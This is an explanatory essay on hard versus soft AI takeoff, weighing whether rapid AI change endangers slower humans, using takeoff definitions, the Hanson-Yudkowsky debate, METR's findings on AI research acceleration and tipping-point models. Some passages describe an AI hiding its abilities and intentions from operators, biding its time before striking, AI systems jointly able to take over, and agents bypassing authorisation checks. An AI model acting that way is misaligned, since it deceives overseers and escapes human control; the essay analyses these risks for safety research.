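# Hard and Soft AI Takeoff: Is Rapid Change Dangerous to the Slower Party?

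## What are hard and soft takeoff, and what does the argument from speed claim?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. A takeoff is hard, or fast, if it takes minutes to months, so that people can hardly respond while it happens. It is soft, or slow, if it takes years or decades. LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the discussion, uses roughly these definitions and says most people find a hard takeoff more precarious.

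People usually consider a hard takeoff more dangerous because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues in its textbook that in a slow takeoff, people who discover a fault in their safety methods can still correct it before AI becomes much more powerful. This reasoning rests on a more general claim, called the argument from speed, that when one party changes much faster than another can respond, the slower party is in danger. If the argument holds, a hard takeoff makes the destruction of humanity more likely. Judging it requires a definition of "fast", a word people in this debate have used to mean several different things.

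### Two yardsticks

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by how long a machine takes to go from human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 6*, summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom also marked two points along the way. At "crossover", the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement. At the other, a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

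The three bands leave gaps, so a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them, and LessWrong's definition of a hard takeoff includes one lasting some months, which Bostrom calls moderate. These are minor problems. A bigger one is that the starting point is unclear, because machines do not reach human level in everything on the same day. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

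In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require judging what counts as human level. Takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) The four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise, any one-year doubling in a growing economy would count as slow, because output would also have doubled over the four years containing that year.

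*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the debate, says the world economy now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still very fast for a government. Suppose that world output doubles between January 2030 and December 2033, then doubles again during 2034. The test counts this as slow. Suppose also that a government needs two years to draft and pass a law and two more to bring it into force. A law begun in January 2030 takes effect in an economy twice the size of the one its drafters studied. If the government then starts a revision, and output keeps doubling every year, the revised law takes effect in an economy sixteen times the size of the one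 that prompted it.

The 2024 LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word "slow" is misleading. In a smooth, or "slow", takeoff, AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one it contributes little until near the end, so the smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date. A policymaker who hears "slow" will probably assume the opposite. One commenter on the post summed up Christiano's slow takeoff as the industrial revolution a hundred times faster, which would squeeze some 150 years into a year and a half. Another thought Christiano had five to ten years in mind.

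Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects economic growth as a measure of takeoff. In a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. He argues that regulators can keep useful products off the market for years, and that an AI with a motive to hide its abilities would not let them show up in output figures. Whether or not his scenario is plausible, he has a point about measurement, because world output reflects only what people have managed to deploy, and a dangerous ability may never have been sold.

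Another commenter on the LessWrong post proposed an interval that may suit the argument from speed better. It starts when senior people in government realize what is coming and ends when AI systems, working together, could take over the world if they wanted to. The commenter admits that both ends are vague, but this is the time in which the slower party could act, and neither Bostrom's clock nor Christiano's test measures it. How much time is enough depends on the party's response time, meaning how long it needs to notice a change, decide and adjust.

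### Fast without a jump

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, that is, without a sudden jump in ability, though people often confuse the two. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. The forecast has no sudden jump, even though all of this happens in about four years.

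Jumps can also happen without a takeoff. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance, and it did not set off a general transformation of society.

Steady AI progress may not look steady to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, and a historian with the right measure would plot both on one smooth curve.

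The number of projects that take off together is a separate question from speed. A single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, or AI could improve across the whole economy at once. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, lists Yudkowsky as expecting both a sudden jump and a single project far ahead, and Christiano as expecting neither. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects no jump but thinks one project could still get massively ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this distinction may matter more in practice than duration, because it determines whether to influence a handful of developers or society at large. It matters less for the argument from speed, because many fast systems could leave people behind just as a single one could.

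### The dispute since the 1960s

The discussion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition does not specify how long the explosion would last.

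In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

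The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could drive such a cycle and spent years leading a team to pursue it. In 1968 the team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team had displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky emphasized how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's failure suggests that having a loop is not enough, though one case does not rule out that a tighter loop would succeed.

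Hanson thought change could be fast, and has argued elsewhere that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months. He disputed the idea that one small project could cause such growth alone.

Bostrom later gave the question a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the optimisation power *O*, the effort going into improving it, divided by the recalcitrance *R*, which is how hard the system is to improve:

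d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

While people do the work, *O* does not depend on *I*, so intelligence grows linearly if effort and difficulty stay constant. After crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so *O* grows with *I*. If *O* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every (*R* ln 2)/*k* units of time. If *R* falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *R* instead rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear again. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on how early crossover comes and how *R* changes afterwards.

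Bostrom expected *O* to rise during the takeoff, which he thought could make it fast or moderate even if *R* did not fall. He thought *R* would probably fall too. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Grace was not persuaded that a project would so soon supply most of its own inputs. She gives the example of Google making its search 10 percent faster when its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast, and feedback that weak would take a very long time to speed up progress noticeably.

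Christiano's 2018 essay took up the gradual view again, without Hanson's expectation that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must have a comparable effect. He argues that an earlier system may contain 95 percent of the technology and have less than a tenth of the impact. In his sharpest example, a small gain in the ability to hide its intentions completely changes how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators will bide its time to avoid getting caught, while one that can hide all of it may strike.

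Yudkowsky and Christiano repeatedly discussed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have most of what human brains have but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas people who build AI will optimise it for usefulness at every step, so no large store of untapped ability should build up. This answer seems to me to weaken the chimpanzee argument without establishing that takeoff will be smooth.

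Christiano's reply removes one reason to expect a jump but does not show that progress will be smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Hardly anything in these exchanges turns on whether speed would be dangerous. The two sides argue mainly about how much warning people will get.

### Three speeds

Thinking speed is how quickly a system gets through a given amount of thought, compared with a person. Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as human ones and would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. Improvement speed is how quickly AI gets better, which is what Bostrom's clock measures. The speed of change in the world is how quickly economies, weapons, jobs and laws change, and Christiano's test measures part of it.

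Yudkowsky's example was meant to show that faster thinking can lead to faster improvement. If human engineers take a year and a half to double the density of transistors on a chip, a naive calculation gives 47 seconds for engineers who think a million times faster. At that scale, however, other inputs would set the pace. If the faster engineers had to wait eighteen months for a chip factory, they would be no quicker at this task than human engineers.

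The three also don't always occur together. Stock-trading programs already act faster than any human trader can follow, and would do so even if nobody improved them again. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which thinks a soft takeoff more likely, expects that even then people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking. Conversely, Yudkowsky remarks that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so a better designer would change little. And the world could change quickly even with an AI that has stopped improving, because firms install it everywhere.

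*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society for similar reasons. It treats how fast capabilities improve and how fast AI spreads as separate sources of disagreement among forecasters, and regards AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator of rapid capability gains.

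### The argument in premises

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set the argument out in four steps in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In condensed form:

1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
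3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human lights.

Control here covers ordinary ways of staying safe, such as noticing a problem while it is small or understanding a situation before choosing a response. *Hard and Soft AI Takeoff* compares it to stopping a car. A driver going 30 metres a second who needs one second to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake, however good the brakes are. The paper also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if little time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable AI agents, the warnings have less time to influence research and decisions.

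The first and third premises of this version contain "may" and "could", so it establishes at most a possibility, and anyone who wants a probability has to supply one separately. The fourth premise doesn't depend on speed and would apply equally if people took two centuries to lose control. Grace, Young and Hart also list counterarguments, including that AI may speed up the response to dangers as well as the dangers themselves.

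Their version concerns people and steering. The argument also has a more general form, in which the slower party could be a species or an institution and need not be steering anything:

1. One party changes conditions on which another party depends, and does so faster than the other can respond.
2. The slower party is then always adjusting to conditions that have already passed. Its lag, the distance by which its adjustment trails behind, grows with the speed of the change.
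3. A party can bear only so much lag without lasting harm. This limit is its safety margin.
4. There is therefore a critical rate of change, above which the slower party can no longer keep up and suffers lasting harm.
5. A hard takeoff is more likely than a soft one to change the conditions that people depend on faster than their critical rate.

It follows that a hard takeoff is more likely to do humanity lasting harm. Concluding that it is also more likely to cause human extinction requires a further step from lasting harm to extinction. The argument doesn't assume hostile AI or a discontinuity. It also doesn't set one speed that is dangerous for everyone, since a party with a short response time or a wide margin can survive changes that would ruin another.

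Each step could fail on its own. Premise 1 depends on how large the gap in speed between AI and people could become. It also assumes that the fast party's activity reaches the slower one, so it matters whether a fast system could keep its activity away from slower beings and whether it would have any reason to hold back. Premises 2 and 3 need to explain how the speed of a change does harm, apart from its size. Geology offers a test of premise 4, because the Earth has gone through large changes at very different rates. The further step to extinction needs a specific route from a hard takeoff to human destruction, and premise 5 depends on whether a soft takeoff would be safer.

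## How large could the speed gap become?

Estimates of how much faster AI could be than people range from a factor of about two to ten million. Most of that spread comes from measuring different things. The largest figures describe how fast a machine might think, and the smallest describe how much faster AI has recently been improving.

### Thinking

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gets ten million by comparing the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. A chip running at 1 gigahertz (GHz) goes through a billion clock cycles a second, while a human neuron fires about 100 times a second (100 Hz):

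1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10,000,000

To help people imagine such a gap, Critch shows a slow-motion video shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly seem to move. The camera apparently recorded 1,300 frames a second and the video plays 50, so the video slows events by a factor of only 26. At a factor of ten million, one second for a person would last 116 days for the machine, and a two-second pause before answering a question would last nearly eight months.

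The arithmetic is right, but neither a clock cycle nor the firing of a neuron is a thought. A chip does a little arithmetic in each cycle, while a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. Suppose a program on a 1 GHz chip can pick out the objects in 60 video frames a second, spending about 17 million cycles on each frame. If a person needs a tenth of a second to recognise what is in one, the program is six times as fast as she is, even though its parts are ten million times as fast as hers.

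The answer also depends on which neurons we compare. The fastest fire about 1,000 times a second and a typical one may fire only about once, so the same division can give a million or a billion. Heat is another obstacle, since a machine that runs its whole reasoning process faster must shed more heat. It could instead use small, quick programs for urgent decisions and large, slow ones for hard problems. The gap may therefore be enormous for reflexes and much smaller for careful reasoning. Some people who reject a factor of ten million still find 100 plausible, which would let a machine do a year's thinking in under four days.

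An AI can also save time by doing many things at once, which increases its capacity without making it think any faster. If it holds a thousand phone conversations simultaneously, it does in an hour what would take one caller 25 working weeks. The people it calls have as little time to compare what they heard as they would if the AI were faster.

Comparisons of whole tasks give far smaller numbers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people about the AI tools they use at work, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. They reported a smaller change in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the benefit. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be adding tasks that weren't worth doing before.

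Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but experiments have had problems too. METR (2026) had been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers, but by February 2026 many developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The study therefore probably lost some of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at once. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

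These figures all compare a person using AI with a person without it, so they include the time the person spends reading, checking and deciding. An AI working alone could go much faster, but only on work it gets right. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed without help rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

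METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It does not measure the model's speed, so a model with a four-hour horizon might take a minute or a day to complete a four-hour task. Horizons also look much shorter on real work than on test problems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon at 80 percent success at about nine minutes for research work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast.

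*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of the abilities AI research needs. Models again did better at coding than at work requiring judgement. One task was to design new evaluations for AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. When a computer can't check the answer, a person has to, so the work can go only as fast as that person can check it.

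### The self-improvement loop

Good and Bostrom described a loop in which AI helps to build better AI. This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though people disagree about how much of the research AI must do for the term to apply. Each advance tends to be harder to find than the last because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and this slows the loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a precise condition for the loop to sustain itself. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method halves the compute needed, *A* doubles. They then ask how much the pace of discovery, meaning the amount added to *A* each year, rises when *A* rises by 1 percent. That response, in percent,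 is the total elasticity *E*. It has two parts:

*E* = *s* + (*a* × *b*)

Here *s* is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, and it is low when ideas are getting harder to find. The strength of the loop through AI is *a* × *b*, where *a* is how much a model's ability rises with efficiency and *b* is how much the pace of discovery rises with ability.

If *E* is above 1, the growth rate of *A* increases as *A* increases, even with a fixed number of researchers and fixed compute, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If *E* is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers or compute.

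For example, let *s* be 0.3 and *a* be 0.5. If *b* is 0.4, *E* is 0.5 and the loop fizzles out. If AI becomes so useful in research that *b* rises to 2.4, *E* is 1.5 and the loop sustains itself. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the next three go as follows:

| Doubling | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
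| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

In the last column, the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of doublings fits into 41 months, so efficiency would become infinite by then if *E* stayed constant. In practice, *E* would change first. Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could lower it, including too little compute for experiments, too little good data, and too few people if AI can do only some parts of research. A loop could sustain itself for a year or two and then fade.

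Full automation doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion either. If new ideas become hard to find quickly enough, fully automated research would still slow down.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The closest outside look at the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on training methods, compute and staffing at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, along with test scores for unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the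 findings at length.

The main published evidence is the trend in a single score that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic calculates it using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The timing fits, because the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Employees' impressions fit too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of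 Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

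There are several objections to the public part of the evidence. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. The drop may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's point that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for it leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

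A new kind of model can also speed up progress, even if AI is doing little of the research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability since 2023 and found that progress had accelerated on three of them. The best fit was a separate trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They improved two to three times as fast as other models.

METR's defenders reply that the published scores were never its main evidence, and that the redacted material made METR more confident in the doubling. That may well be true, but accepting it requires trusting METR's judgement. The public evidence supports some acceleration fairly well and a doubling less well, and it does little to settle how much of the acceleration AI caused.

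Anthropic had set a threshold at the same point, where AI makes two years of progress happen in one. In August it estimated its speed-up at less than two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

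### Why tenfold research gives only twofold progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the employees' factor of 12 and METR's factor of two may both be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, making two in total. If total growth rises to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must improve three times as fast to contribute the other three. Cotra's own range for this step is two to three.

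Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute grows no faster than before, finding improvements three times as fast requires nine times the labour, and Cotra's range becomes four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to roughly ten but stresses that it is very uncertain.

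Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done per hour. She calculates that even this gain in research speed only doubles the speed at which the models improve.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

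Doubling the pace of progress does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic is still adding staff and compute. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if these inputs grow steadily and *E* stays below 1, efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to 1 / (1 − *E*). Raising *E* from 0.4 to 0.7 then doubles the long-run growth rate, but progress still depends on people adding inputs.

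Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research was too weak to sustain itself. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at that rate, compared with the roughly fourfold increase needed. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been rising.

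The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. That shortfall is much larger than the gap between 9 and 15 percent, although the two estimates may not measure strength in the same way. Naam expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with other technologies, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion. He notes that in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

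Others have drawn more alarming conclusions from METR's report. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which faster research keeps producing faster research, implies superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected much less acceleration, says the report makes superintelligence in one to two years seem much more likely. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

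Cotra's own calculation gives a reason for caution about such extrapolations, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to hold progress at its new pace. Further acceleration therefore depends mainly on whether AI's usefulness in research rises faster than the difficulty of the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

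People dispute whether AI progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, and the answer depends on the measure. In the scenario, AI research does not speed up this much until early 2027, so the real world is a few months ahead on METR's figures. It is far behind on Naam's, because the scenario projected AI that could do tasks more than a hundred times as long as those AI reliably does inside OpenAI and Google. Both sets of figures could be right if many short, supervised tasks add up to much faster research. People would then still be involved in the work, and their response time would still limit its speed.

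### Experiments, construction and energy

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project spent thinking, as with Yudkowsky's fast engineers, who still have to wait for a chip factory. If developing a drug takes 30 days of design and 300 days of trials, designers who think ten million times as fast still need 300 days for the trials, so the project is only 9 percent shorter.

Some of the limits are physical. Moving a machine at a hundred times its usual speed takes 10,000 times the kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, and engineers did not build existing machines to withstand that strain. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, which would be a wait of over a week for a mind running ten million times as fast as a person's. Building factories and power stations takes longer still. Cunningham and colleagues note that power, capital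 and the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply of compute, which would slow the improvement of AI. But AI could also raise the money for more compute by making the economy more productive.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much such limits hold back a very intelligent system. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability *β* an agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, its chance of choosing one of these is

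*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent agent with *β* = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of picking a productive one, and an ordinary agent with *β* = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance. The better agent therefore makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the two values of *β*, but never exceeds it.

A test takes the same time whoever chooses it. If a project needs 100 successful tests, one after another, and each takes a week, an agent that always chooses correctly needs just under two years. An agent that chooses correctly a tenth of the time, and almost never succeeds by luck otherwise, needs about 19 years. Superior intelligence would save about 17 years in this case, but the project would still take much longer than a month.

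Luuk simulated a physical setting, where a test takes 100 units of time, and a digital one, where it takes one. The perfect agent finished in 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this difference follows from the test times he chose, so the simulations illustrate his argument more than they confirm it.

The ceiling of nine also depends on the *β* he chose for the ordinary agent, since a perfect agent has *β* = 1 by definition. The superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. More important, intelligence in this model never makes a test shorter. A better scientist might design one experiment that settles ten questions, replace some experiments with simulations or run a hundred at once. If the 100 tests in the example did not depend on one another, a laboratory with enough equipment could finish them in a week.

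When progress requires a long series of physical tests, each depending on the last, no amount of intelligence can make it instantaneous. This is a strong reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI invents and builds a new technology in a single day.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where a system can try something and see the result almost immediately. He also accepts that a catastrophe might need no new discovery. A sufficiently intelligent system with the right knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, or take control of something dangerous that only a narrow permission protects, and most of the slow work for either is already done.

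People can also deliberately slow digital work down. When Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary one in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delay slows a fast agent proportionally more because the agent spends so little time on everything else. Requiring authorisation works only if the agent can't bypass it, and anyone competing on speed has a reason to drop the requirement.

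### Where the gap is widest and narrowest

The gap is widest in digital work that a computer can check automatically, such as formal mathematics and much of programming. An AI doing this work doesn't have to wait for a laboratory or a person, and it could plausibly be 100 or more times as fast as people at tasks it can already do reliably. The gap is narrowest in construction, medical trials and anything that requires people's consent, where an AI that thinks a million times as fast might save only months.

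AI research falls in between, because the work is digital but training a new model takes time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so even a company whose progress had roughly doubled was producing a new one every month or two. To improve much faster than that, AI would need much shorter training runs or ways to get better without long ones. A takeoff lasting only days would also have to use existing computers, since nobody could build new ones in time.

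## Why does fast change harm a party that adapts slowly?

A party that adapts slowly is adapted to conditions that have already passed. This does little harm when conditions change slowly, because the recent past is much like the present. When conditions change quickly, the present can differ so much from the recent past that the old adaptation stops working. Two simple models, which mathematicians use to study the climate and other systems under changing conditions, make this idea precise. Neither includes any assumptions about AI.

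### Lag and the safety margin

Suppose we measure change in years of ordinary progress, where one unit is as much change as a normal year used to bring. Let *r* be the number of units that arrive in a calendar year, so that *r* = 10 packs a decade of change into one year. Let *T* be the party's response time in calendar years. A government that always acts on a picture of the world *T* years old then trails behind by

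lag = *r* × *T*

Most parties adjust continuously, and faster when they are further behind. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues analyse this case in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). If the party closes the gap at a speed equal to its lag divided by *T*, the lag grows until that speed matches the rate of change, *r*, and then settles at *r* × *T*. The party stays safe if this lag is less than its safety margin, so its critical rate is the margin divided by *T*.

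For example, a government might have a response time of two years and a safety margin of five years of ordinary progress. At *r* = 1 its lag is two years, so it copes. Its critical rate is 5 / 2 = 2.5. If the pace jumps from 1 to 3, the lag rises towards six years and passes the margin after about 2.8 calendar years. If the pace jumps to 10, the lag rises towards 20 years and passes the margin in a little over four months, so the government suffers harm long before it could complete a single response.

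Only the product of *r* and *T* matters. If change becomes ten times as fast and the government also responds ten times as fast, *r* is 10, *T* is 0.2 and the lag is still two years. A government whose response time grew from two years to six would fail even at the ordinary pace of change.

The total size of the change matters too, because a party can't fall further behind than conditions have moved. If our government starts with no lag, it can tolerate four years of progress overnight. It can tolerate a rate of about 8 if change stops after six years' worth of progress, and about 3.1 if it stops after ten. The limit of 2.5 applies to change that continues indefinitely. A takeoff is by definition a very large change, so its size probably won't protect the slower party. But a single rapid advance in AI may be too small to do harm at any speed.

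So far *r* has been constant, but AI progress may be exponential. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021) work through an exponential example in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*. If the party's response time is one year and conditions grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 (about 65 percent a year), the party stays at two-thirds of the current level, so the gap grows in proportion to that level. At a rate of 0.05, the party is only about 5 percent short.

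How dangerous this is depends on whether people can bear a fixed amount of lag or a fixed percentage. If they can bear only a fixed amount, exponential progress will eventually push the lag past that limit at any growth rate, and a slower takeoff only postpones the harm. If they can bear being, say, 10 percent behind, a slow enough takeoff never harms them. The equation includes no such limit, so the person using the model has to choose which kind to add.

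### When the safe state moves too fast

In the second model, the breaking point comes from the equation itself. In *Rate-Induced Tipping*, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023) describe two ways changing conditions can push a system out of a safe state. In one, conditions reach a critical level at which the safe state disappears, and the system fails however slowly conditions changed. In the other, called rate-induced tipping, a safe state exists at every moment but moves too fast for the system to follow.

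Some nerve cells behave in the second way. They tolerate a high voltage if it rises slowly, but fire if it rises quickly enough.

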